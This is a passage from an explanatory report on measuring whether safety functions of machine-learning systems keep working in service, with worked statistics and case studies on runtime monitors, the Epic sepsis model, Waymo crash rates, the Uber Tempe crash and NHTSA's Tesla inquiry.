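Both versions succeed 99.6% of the time, but the new one fails on four recordings that the old one handled. Engineers should look at those four for a common feature, such as a crouching person. To judge whether the new version is worse overall, they need only the recordings on which the versions disagree. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, and the probability that six disagreements all favour the old version is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%.

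A replay can rule out a bad update, but it cannot establish that an update meets the criterion, because it does not show whether the truck stops. To establish that, the company needs to have the truck make new approaches with the new version.

The company could send the drivers' language-model assistant 100 fixed questions every day to detect when a vendor has altered it. If the assistant's probability of failing each question rose from 0.5% to 5%, it would fail at least one question on 99% of days. If the probability rose to only 1%, it would fail at least one on 63% of days, but an unchanged assistant would also do so on 39% of days. Detecting such a small change therefore requires a longer test.

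### How runtime monitors work

While a truck is working, the company cannot stage approaches, so it relies on the runtime monitor to infer from indirect signs whether the braking function is still reliable. Engineers use four main kinds of sign.

| Sign | How the monitor obtains it | A failure it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual input | It compares the input, for example its brightness, with the training data | The model misses a person in an ordinary-looking image |
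| Model uncertainty | It uses the model's confidence or internal values, or the spread among several models | The model is confidently wrong, or all the models make the same error |
| Disagreement with a physical model or a second channel | It compares a measurement with a calculated value or with another sensor | The fault affects both channels, or leaves the measurement unchanged |
| Implausible output | It applies a rule, for example that a person cannot vanish between two images | The model never marked the person, so there is no output to check |

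*Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring* (Godbole, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for nuclear equipment in which an algorithm estimates what the sensors should read if a pump has no fault, and the monitor compares this estimate with the actual readings. No comparable calculation gives the correct image of a warehouse aisle, but a second sensor could still provide a check, for instance by detecting an obstacle where the camera system had found nothing.

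A monitor also needs a planned response. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying, for each monitored condition, the assumption being checked, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who is responsible for resolving the event. For the truck's lens, the assumption is that the camera can detect people at the truck's stopping distance. The smear experiment would supply the threshold. The response is to turn on the lamp and slow the truck to walking speed, and the shift supervisor could be responsible for clearing the warning.

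### Whether the signal follows the safety function

A monitor can be very good at recognising unusual images but poor at predicting when the detector will miss a person. Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on their unaltered runway images. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the intended range for landing. The second compared four properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edges, with those of the training images. The third compared the detector's internal values with those from its correct detections. The shares in the table are derived from their results.

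| Monitor | Images rejected | Detector errors caught | Rejected images that contained an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft position and attitude | 21% | 23% | 22% |
| Image properties | 19% | 20% | 21% |
| Internal values | 11% | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 41% | 48% | 24% |

The detector made errors on 20% of all images, so a monitor that rejected images at random would have 20% in the last column. The checks on position and image properties did hardly better than that. All three monitors together caught about half of the errors, but rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41%. The error rate was 17.7% among the images they accepted, compared with 20.2% among all images. The position check does not identify the detector's errors, but an operator may still want to use it to keep the detector within its intended conditions, even if the detector also works outside them.

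On altered images, the image-property monitor reacted too strongly to some changes and too weakly to others. With mild noise, it rejected almost every image, although the detector was right on 68% of the images. With a medium frosted-glass effect, which resembles a smeared lens, the detector was wrong on 39% of the images and the monitor caught less than a sixth of those errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

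Zimmermann and colleagues found the same weakness in monitors for person detection. They set each monitor to reject about 5% of the images in which the detector found everyone, then measured the share of people the detector found in the images the monitor accepted. With each of three novelty-based monitors, the share was between 65.1% and 65.5%, compared with 64.3% without a monitor.

Their own monitor raised it to 84.5%. This monitor combines the detector's internal signals with those of a general-purpose image model, and they trained it on images labelled by whether the detector had missed anyone. A simpler monitor, trained on the same labels but without the detector's signals, reached only 69.1%, so those signals contributed a great deal.

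The new monitor's advantage shrank on the six collections of unusual pictures. Without a monitor, the detector found 29.1% of the people in them. It found 34.2% with the new monitor and 29.8% to 32.8% with the novelty monitors. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for unfamiliar images too, but its results contradict this. A company that trains such a monitor on past misses should not expect it to recognise misses with a new cause equally well.

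Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, a preprint about driver assistance, tested a monitor for the health of the camera itself. A neural network estimates the severity *s* of 12 kinds of degradation on a scale from 0 to 1. The health score multiplies them together:

*H* = (1 − *s*₁)^*w*₁ × (1 − *s*₂)^*w*₂ × … × (1 − *s*₁₂)^*w*₁₂

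The exponents *w* give more weight to dangerous kinds of problems, so one severe problem can lower the score even if everything else is fine. A covered lens has an exponent of 1.84, so the score falls below the warning threshold of 0.8 at a severity of about 0.11.

The monitor warned of all 12 kinds of degradation as they became more severe, but the object detector lost 20% of its performance in only seven. In those seven, the warning came before the loss by an average of 0.47 on the severity scale. This is not a lead time in seconds, since a splash of mud can reach full severity at once. The detector's average confidence gave no warning before the loss.

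For a covered lens, the health score correlated only weakly with the detector's performance, at 0.25. Aher explains that the cover might not hide any of the objects in the image. A low health score can therefore be a good reason to wipe the lens, but it cannot show whether the truck still meets its criterion.

Agreement between several models can mislead in the opposite direction. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a road test at 25 miles per hour in which all the models failed to detect the object at the critical point. Their predictions hardly varied, so a monitor that relies on disagreement between models would not have raised an alarm.

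Engineers should therefore score monitors by the harm they help prevent. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) does this with a measure of safety gained. During its smear experiment, the company can record whether the lamp came on and whether the truck stopped in time. The approaches where the truck failed to stop in time and the lamp stayed off matter most, and a test of the monitor alone would not reveal them.

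### The nuclear regulator's anomaly detector

The NRC's staff ran into similar limits with reactor pumps, which are much easier to measure than a warehouse aisle. In *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring*, Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues (2025) built an anomaly detector for the recirculation pumps of a boiling water reactor, using a training simulator instead of a real plant. They trained the detector on about four hours of normal operation at full power. It received seven readings every second: the reactor's power, plus the flow and two seal pressures for each of two pumps.

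The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It learns to reconstruct normal readings well, so a large reconstruction error suggests something is wrong. The researchers tested it in 27 one-hour simulated runs, each with a runaway pump or a failed seal. It flagged the fault in all 27, after 7.4 seconds on average, although the slowest 5% of detections took more than 42.5 seconds. A second network then classified every fault correctly.

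The researchers next simulated a leak in a heat exchanger tube, and the detector could not distinguish it from normal operation. They attribute this to the choice of readings, which did not capture the leak's effect. When they retrained the second network to recognise the leak too, its performance on the original six faults also got worse.

The first alarm threshold was the largest reconstruction error in the training data, and it caused false alarms because some normal data exceeded it. This is unsurprising, since if the next four hours are statistically like the first four, there is an even chance that they contain a larger error. The researchers doubled the threshold, which makes small faults harder to detect, and did not report a false-alarm rate for either threshold.

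The 27 detections show that the method can work for sudden pump faults at full power in clean, simulated data. The tests did not cover reduced power, slowly developing faults or data from a real plant. Even if the 27 runs had been a random sample of real faults, they would show only, with 95% confidence, that the detector misses fewer than about 11% of such faults.

*Technical Assessment of the Application of Digital Twin and Prognostic Tools* (Chen, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry guide to pump monitoring. The guide's first step is to identify the faults that the programme can detect and their symptoms. The invented company should also list the degraded conditions that its monitor cannot detect. The monitor checks for dirt, glare and blur, so the list would include new work clothes.

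### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor that performs well in experiments can still produce mostly false alarms in use, because experimenters create far more degradation than normally occurs. Suppose the truck's monitor gives an alarm on 95% of shifts in which the camera is badly impaired and on 2% of shifts in which it is sound. Suppose also that each of the 50 trucks works 200 shifts a year, for a fleet total of 10,000.

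| Truck shifts with an impaired camera | Real alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |

If *π* is the share of shifts with an impaired camera, *s* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

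*sπ* / [*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)].

If one shift in 1,000 is impaired, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real. An experiment can estimate *s*, and also *f* if it includes enough normal operation, but not *π*, which depends on how often lenses get dirty in this warehouse.

Two hundred false alarms a year amount to four per truck, which is acceptable if the driver only has to wipe the lens each time. But if the monitor checked every minute with the same 2% false-alarm rate, a driver would see about ten false alarms in an eight-hour shift. The company should therefore state the false-alarm rate per shift, not per image or per check.

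### When a person is the fallback

Frequent false alarms may also weaken the driver's response. Aher warns that they can erode drivers' trust, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists alert overload as one way monitoring fails. But none of the monitor experiments above measured what a person did after an alarm, so they cannot show whether the truck's warning function works. To show that it does, the company would need the kind of evidence about its drivers that the nuclear rules require for manual action.

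The company could get this evidence by weakening the fallback. For several weeks, one randomly chosen group of drivers would see the lamp only when the monitor detects a problem, while another group would also see several false warnings per shift. The company would then stage one warning for each driver and count how many slow to walking speed within the time allowed. The warning would be unannounced, because drivers who expect a test would probably respond better than usual. To keep the test safe, the staged warning should occur on a truck with a clean camera, in an aisle without pedestrians.

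If 90% of drivers respond in one group and 70% in the other, the company needs about 60 drivers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Repeated warnings to the same driver would add less information than warnings to different drivers, as with repeated approaches at one site.

The warning function works only if the monitor gives the alarm and the driver responds. If the monitor catches 95% of impaired cameras and 90% of drivers respond, the function would work in about 86% of cases. That would fall to about 67% if only 70% of drivers respond. The company should enter the combined figure in the record for the warning function, along with the number of false alarms drivers were seeing when their response was measured.

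## What data from systems in use show

Data from systems in use reflect real conditions, including some that nobody thought to test. The invented company, for example, can learn only from daily operation how often lenses get dirty in its warehouse or how often people step in front of a truck. But nobody controls what happens during daily operation, and a failure may go unnoticed.

### Ways to measure a function in use

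The most direct measure is the harm that the function is meant to prevent. For the truck, this harm is too rare to be informative. If the function only just met its criterion, the fleet would have an average of 0.1 serious injuries a year from missed demands. If it failed ten times as often, there would still be a 37% chance of a year without any.

A proxy indicator is an event that happens more often than the harm and that the company expects to rise and fall with it, such as a driver braking hard at the last moment. A proxy can also change for unrelated reasons. Hard stops could become less frequent because the aisles are safer, or because drivers have begun to leave the braking to the automatic system.

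The company can also audit a random sample of recordings, including those in which nothing seems to have gone wrong. Suppose drivers brake for people 20,000 times a year. If reviewers check a random 598 of these encounters and find that the model detected the person in time in every one, they can be 95% confident that it detects people late or not at all in fewer than 0.5% of such encounters. The probability of failure on demand may be higher, because the sample leaves out people for whom the driver did not brake, and whatever kept the driver from seeing them may also have hidden them from the camera.

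Finally, the company can compare the model's detections with a second source of data, such as radio tags in the workers' vests. If a tag is in the truck's path and the model has marked nobody, reviewers can watch the recording to check whether the model missed someone. This comparison cannot detect when the model misses someone without a tag, such as a visitor.

### Safety performance indicators

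UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires companies to keep checking the safety case against data from their fleet and to act when the data contradict it (*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, 2024). They do this with safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities tied to claims in the safety case. Each indicator has a threshold, and crossing it casts doubt on the claim. How smoothly a car corners is normally not such an indicator, because a rougher ride does not contradict any claim about collisions.

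The claim for the truck is that braking fails on at most one demand in 200. At that limit, it would miss an average of one demand a year. The company could count missed demands over 12 months. The table shows how different thresholds for that count would work if the misses follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events.

| Missed demands that trigger a review of the claim | Chance of a review in a year if the truck is at the limit | Chance if it fails four times as often |
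|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 91% |
| 3 | 8% | 76% |
| 4 | 2% | 57% |

With a threshold of three, the company would overlook a fourfold increase in about one year in four. These figures hold only if the company learns of every missed demand. If it learned of only half, its chance of catching the increase would fall from 76% to 32%. The company should therefore also investigate every miss, and use the threshold to decide when to determine the claimed rate again.

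A set of indicators can also leave parts of the safety case unchecked. *Towards an Argument Pattern* proposes further indicators, called meta-SPIs, to validate the set. For example, the company might count the missed demands discovered while every indicator was within its threshold. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, link measurements to a system's safety architecture and the risk model behind it. In the warehouse, this would mean replacing the estimate of 200 demands a year with the measured number and recalculating the limit.

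### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have been checking models in use for longer than warehouses have. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

Independent researchers then tested the model on hospitals' own patients, most prominently in a validation published in 2021. They measured its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports values from 0.47 to 0.83 across several validations. One possible reason for the poor results is that the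 model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a high score after that is of little help.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version was better in all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

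The researchers set the alert threshold in each system so that the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases in the study before onset. The last column below corrects for patients the study excluded because they developed sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available.

| Health system | Score needed for an alert | AUC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Share of all sepsis cases flagged in advance |
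|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 42% |
| Oregon | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 51% |
| Emory | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 48% |

A hospital that copied another's threshold could flag far too many patients or far too few, and it could not tell this from the AUC. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but four in five of its flagged patients never developed sepsis, partly because sepsis was rarer there than in the other health systems.

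The results also depend on what the researchers count. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues judged each score in Michigan by whether sepsis followed within four hours, they found that clinicians would have had to evaluate 69 alerts for each true case. The researchers recommend that hospitals validate the model locally and suppress repeated alerts. The study also gives the 100 or more organisations with the original version a reason to replace it.

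### Accuracy can hide a change in patients

A hospital that has validated a model locally might then track only its accuracy. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* examined whether this reveals a change in the patients. The study compared three methods for detecting shifts in the data, using chest X-rays from when COVID-19 emerged as well as artificial changes. It concluded that monitoring performance alone is not a good proxy for detecting these shifts. How well the other methods worked depended heavily on the number of images and the patients' characteristics.

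A model's average performance can look steady even when it does worse on a new group of patients. Suppose a model finds 90% of pneumonia cases overall, but only 70% in a new group that comes to make up 5% of cases. The overall rate falls to 89%. A hospital that checks 400 pneumonia cases a month would not notice the drop, because chance alone moves its monthly figure by about 1.5 percentage points.

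Laboratory tests of runtime monitors showed that images can shift without making the model less accurate. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* addresses what has changed, and what action is justified, when signals disagree. A hospital that detects a shift still needs experts to label a sample of the new images before it can tell whether patients are at risk.

Some methods try to avoid this labelling. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes one that detects changes in how scanners acquire images by tracking shifts in the distribution of the model's scores. This is useful because a new scanner may raise or lower all the scores, so that a fixed threshold no longer gives the intended balance between missed cases and false alarms. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* points out that such thresholds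 depend on the validation data remaining representative. But scores can also rise because more patients are ill, and a hospital that automatically adjusted for this would cancel a correct signal.

### Recalls and adverse-event reports

US regulators have data on a much larger number of AI devices, but mostly on problems that somebody recognised. If a radiologist overlooks the same tumour as the software, neither the radiologist nor the patient may ever have a reason to file a report. According to *From model failure to system harm*, 16% of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning described actual harm, 9% described consequences for the delivery of care and 4% described near misses. The paper notes that such reports cannot be used to calculate a reliable rate of harm, because nobody knows how many uses they represent.

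The main US database for these reports, MAUDE, covers all kinds of medical devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions how well MAUDE captures problems with the 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by August 2024.

*From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 study in which companies had recalled 43 of 903 authorised AI devices, or 4.8%. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* reports recall rates of 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 12.1% for products that combine software with hardware. The most common problem, cited for 12 recalled devices, was how people used the software. Unexpected or doubtful output, the category closest to a model error, was cited for 10.

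These rates are weak evidence about any one function. A company may recall a device because of its hardware, and a faulty model that few hospitals use may go unnoticed. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* reports that more devices have reached the market continuously since 2010, and the number of recalls will probably rise as this continues. In another 2026 analysis, 44.9% of radiology devices had changed software versions, so a report is useful only if it names the version.

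The FDA appears not to have decided how manufacturers should measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in use. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that on 30 September 2025 the agency asked the public for practical approaches, including ways to detect and mitigate changes in performance over time. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* states that it is for discussion only and is neither draft nor final guidance.

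### Crash rates of driverless cars

Data on driverless cars are better than data on medical devices because US rules require companies to report even minor crashes. Calculating a crash rate also takes mileage, which no national rule requires companies to report. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its mileage, but other companies release little or none.

On its safety data page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury-crash rate because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. The company's largest peer-reviewed comparison, from 2025, covers 56.7 million miles and found the greatest reduction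 in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made an independent comparison in a preprint, *Rise of the machines*, covering about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. To make the crashes comparable with police data on human drivers, they read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They excluded 78% of the crashes as too minor. The human drivers in the comparison drove about 222 billion miles in the same areas and years, again excluding freeways.

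| Comparison and type of crash | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: all that merit a police report | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Independent: with a pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| Independent: with a cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
| Company: any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.18 (0.15 to 0.21) |
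| Company: serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.15) |
| Company: injury, with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.16) |
| Company: injury, with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 0.14 (0.06 to 0.26) |

The intervals in the company rows come from applying the standard Poisson method to the crash counts, which treats the human rate as exact. They therefore reflect chance but not errors in the benchmark, and the choice of benchmark affects the result. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 in police data for a broader area. The estimated reduction in the city is 90% in Waymo's comparison and 76% in Teoh and colleagues'. Over all cities, the estimates are close, at 82% and 81%, because the company's figures are higher for both Waymo and human drivers.

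*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, in a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest generation of vehicles. The second figure addresses the objection that the human drivers include people in old cars. Injury figures also make the driving look somewhat safer than it is, because a driverless car may be empty. In the independent comparison, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside.

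The combined evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers in these places is strong, but it does not extend to other companies. Teoh and colleagues also caution that crashing less than human drivers, some of whom are drunk or distracted, does not by itself make a fleet safe.

### Why a good crash rate does not clear one function

A driverless car must stop for a school bus that is letting children off. Some driverless cars in service have failed to do this, usually without hitting anyone, and crash rates do not include failures that cause no collision.

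Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and has 67 injury crashes, matching Waymo's reported rate. It meets 20,000 stopped school buses and illegally passes 1,000 of them, or 5%. If one illegal pass in 10,000 hits a child, the failure adds 0.1 injury crashes a year. The crash total typically varies by about eight from year to year by chance, so nobody could detect the failure from it, even though a 5% failure rate would be unacceptable for this function.

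Dividing crashes by type helps only partly. The independent comparison included only three cyclist crashes, so Waymo's rate could have been anywhere from a third of the human rate to more than three times that rate. The company's later, larger dataset makes a higher rate of cyclist injuries than that of human drivers unlikely. But even a precise rate of pedestrian crashes combines those around school buses with those at crossings, in car parks and everywhere else people walk. It also combines many software versions, so a fault in the newest one could go unnoticed for months.

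Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety*, proposes treating safety as a set of constraints a system must satisfy, instead of one risk to minimise. Under this approach, a car's good record at intersections cannot compensate for passing school buses. Waymo decides whether a system is safe enough before release, using its safety framework and safety case rather than its crash comparison.

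To measure the function directly, an operator has to count stopped school buses and record whether the car stopped and stayed stopped at each one. If the operator relies on the car's own software to find the buses, it will miss those the software did not recognise. A camera on the bus would provide a second source of data.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Serious consequences may take time to become known. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and lists a crash as unknown if the report has not arrived by publication. Only about three of its crashes count as serious so far, so three late reports confirming serious injuries would roughly double the number.

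A company can allow for delays in discovering failures by counting only cases old enough for their outcome to be known, but it then learns of changes late. It can also estimate the final total by scaling up recent figures. If 40% of failures normally come to light within a month and last month's total is ten so far, the final number will be about 25. This works only if the usual delay stays the same. If a new reporting form brought failures to light faster, the system could appear to have suddenly got worse.

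Hospitals never learn what happened to some patients, for example because they went to another hospital. A hospital can still calculate the lowest and highest possible share of patients whose illness the model missed. If a model raised no alarm for 1,000 patients, five of them became seriously ill and another 50 cannot be traced, that share is between 0.5% and 5.5% of the 1,000. To narrow this range, staff could try harder to reach a random sample of the 50, although the patients they still cannot reach may be the sickest.

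### Outcomes that change because of the prediction

A warning that works prevents the harm and so looks like a false alarm. With the sepsis model, a false alarm could also be counted as a correct prediction. The definition of sepsis in Wong and colleagues' study requires organ dysfunction, a culture test and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the test and the antibiotics, and a patient whose organs are failing for another reason would then count as a correctly predicted case. The share of patients with sepsis stayed close to its earlier level in all four systems, which is evidence against a large net effect, but the two errors could partly cancel out.

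The researchers also measured the new model's performance up to the moment clinicians first acted on a suspicion of sepsis. The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so the model did more than repeat what staff already suspected. But clinicians may have acted because of an earlier alert.

A model that runs silently does not influence anyone. The original sepsis model ran this way during the study, calculating scores that no longer triggered alerts, but its patients were still affected because staff were responding to alerts from the new version. A hospital could also withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients, which would give the clearest evidence but is hard to justify once it believes that the alerts help.

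In the hypothetical truck example, reviewers can judge from the recording whether the truck was about to hit someone, even though the company cannot know whether a driver would have braked half a second after the automatic system did. They should review every automatic stop this way, because otherwise the company cannot tell prevented collisions from needless braking.

### Rare demands and failures that nobody reports

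With about 200 demands a year, the truck company will need years to learn much from missed demands alone. It could pool data with other users of the same truck if their lighting and layouts are similar. It can also watch for late detections in the far more common encounters where the driver brakes.

A control chart called CUSUM, which FAMOS lists among the methods for monitoring clinical AI, can detect a gradual rise in such events. Each week, staff add the new count *x* to a running sum *C* and subtract an allowance *k*, but never let the sum fall below zero:

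*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Suppose reviewers check 200 recordings a week, the weekly allowance is two late detections, and a running sum of five triggers an investigation. Weekly counts of 1, 0, 3, 4, 3 and 3 give sums of 0, 0, 1, 3, 4 and 5. The sum triggers an investigation in the sixth week, although no single week's count looks alarming. However, a chart of late detections cannot show a problem that affects only encounters in which drivers fail to brake.

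Unreported failures are harder to deal with because they make a system's record look better than it is. If a company punishes drivers for near misses, its figures may improve because drivers stop reporting near misses. The company can estimate the number of missing failures by comparing two independent sources. Suppose drivers report eight missed detections in a month, an audit finds 12, and four appear in both. The audit found half of the drivers' cases. If it also found half of the cases the drivers didn't report, the total is 24. The two sources together identified 16, so about eight remain unknown.

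Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that failures found by one source are no more likely than other failures to be found by the second. But drivers and reviewers both tend to notice a person in full view and overlook one in dark clothing behind a rack. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so 24 is closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

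## Incidents in which a function failed in service

Failure counts from a fleet seldom show why a company believed a function was working. Accident investigators can often find out, because they can obtain logs, design documents and the dates of internal decisions. Two US agencies produced most of the evidence in the three cases below. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for causes and makes recommendations, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order manufacturers to recall vehicles.

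The cases concern an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Tesla software that may not recognise when its cameras are impaired, and Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses. The useful questions about each are which function failed, what criterion applied, what people knew about the problem, who judged the function fit for use, and what they wrote down. A function record could have changed the judgment that the function was fit only if it had contained something the responsible people did not know, or if having to justify the decision in writing had made them reconsider.

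### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The function that failed was braking for a person in the car's path. But according to the NTSB's final report, the software indicated no sensor or system failure during the trip.

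| Seconds before impact | What the software or the operator did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | It switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", its label for unknown objects |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other", partly in the path, and planned to steer around her |
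| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore treated her as stationary or as traffic moving along the next lane. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

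Uber limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 metres per second squared each second. The software treated a situation as an emergency when braking within these limits could not prevent a collision. It then waited for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If braking within the limits still could not prevent the collision after that second, the software only slowed the car gradually. The delay could therefore help only if the situation changed or the operator acted. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres.

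Calculations from the logged speeds show that the car needed about 42 metres to stop within these limits, so the software had to recognise the danger about 2.3 seconds before impact. It did so about a second too late. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity on that road. If it had braked that hard from 1.2 seconds before impact, with a quarter of a second for the brakes to respond, it would have hit the woman at less than 20 mph. The software could obey all the limits and still hit someone at 39 mph, so they were not a performance criterion for protecting pedestrians.

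The operator was the main protection in an emergency. Uber's written procedures told operators to watch the road and keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. This operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Uber had a camera facing her but rarely reviewed the recordings, and it had stopped putting a second operator in each car. The Volvo's own emergency braking was always switched off when Uber's software was driving.

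Uber itself judged the car fit for testing. The NTSB found that Arizona had no safety-focused approval process for such tests and that companies could choose whether to send the federal government a safety self-assessment. It recommended making these self-assessments mandatory.

Uber's engineers would have learned nothing new from recording the braking delay, because they had designed it. An entry on operating conditions might have done more to change Uber's decision. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The test route included a stretch of road without sidewalks, where the city later counted 66 pedestrians in a day, although a nearby concert probably raised the number. Anyone who had to list the people a car might meet there would have had a reason to notice the omission.

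A record would also have needed evidence that operators could brake in time. Nuclear plants have to provide similar evidence before they let a person replace an automatic action. If inattention was common, a random sample of Uber's cabin recordings would probably have revealed it. But the NTSB also found that Uber had an inadequate safety culture, so somebody there might have signed the record without watching any recordings.

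After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't prevent a collision. Uber also put a second operator back in each car. The company told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking for the woman more than four seconds before impact. This is evidence that the changes address this crash, but one replayed encounter provides little evidence of how often the software would fail in others.

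### Tesla's detection of impaired cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises, and it uses only cameras to observe the road. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when conditions such as glare, fog or dust impair the cameras, and to warn the driver. The runtime monitor and lamp on the invented warehouse truck have the same function.

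The investigation began in October 2024 with four crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage in March 2026, reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. The second stage, an engineering analysis, covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). Opening this analysis does not mean that the agency has found a defect.

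The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it under a federal crash-reporting order on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, which the agency believes may have led to under-reporting of these crashes.

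In July 2026, NHTSA was still asking how well the detection software worked. Many of the questions in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) correspond to entries in a function record.

| NHTSA's request to Tesla | Corresponding entry in a function record |
|---|---|
| Which reduced-visibility conditions can the system not recognise? | Operating conditions |
| How long does it take to recognise a condition and alert the driver? | Criterion and evidence |
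| How many correct detections, false alarms and misses did tests produce, and at what threshold? | Evidence |
| Why did Tesla change the alert in 2024? | Determination and its reasons |
| By how much did Tesla expect each update to reduce crashes, and by how much did it do so? | Evidence after a change |

The agency gave Tesla until 12 August to respond. The request alone does not show that Tesla lacked any of this information, and the company may have had good answers to all of these questions.

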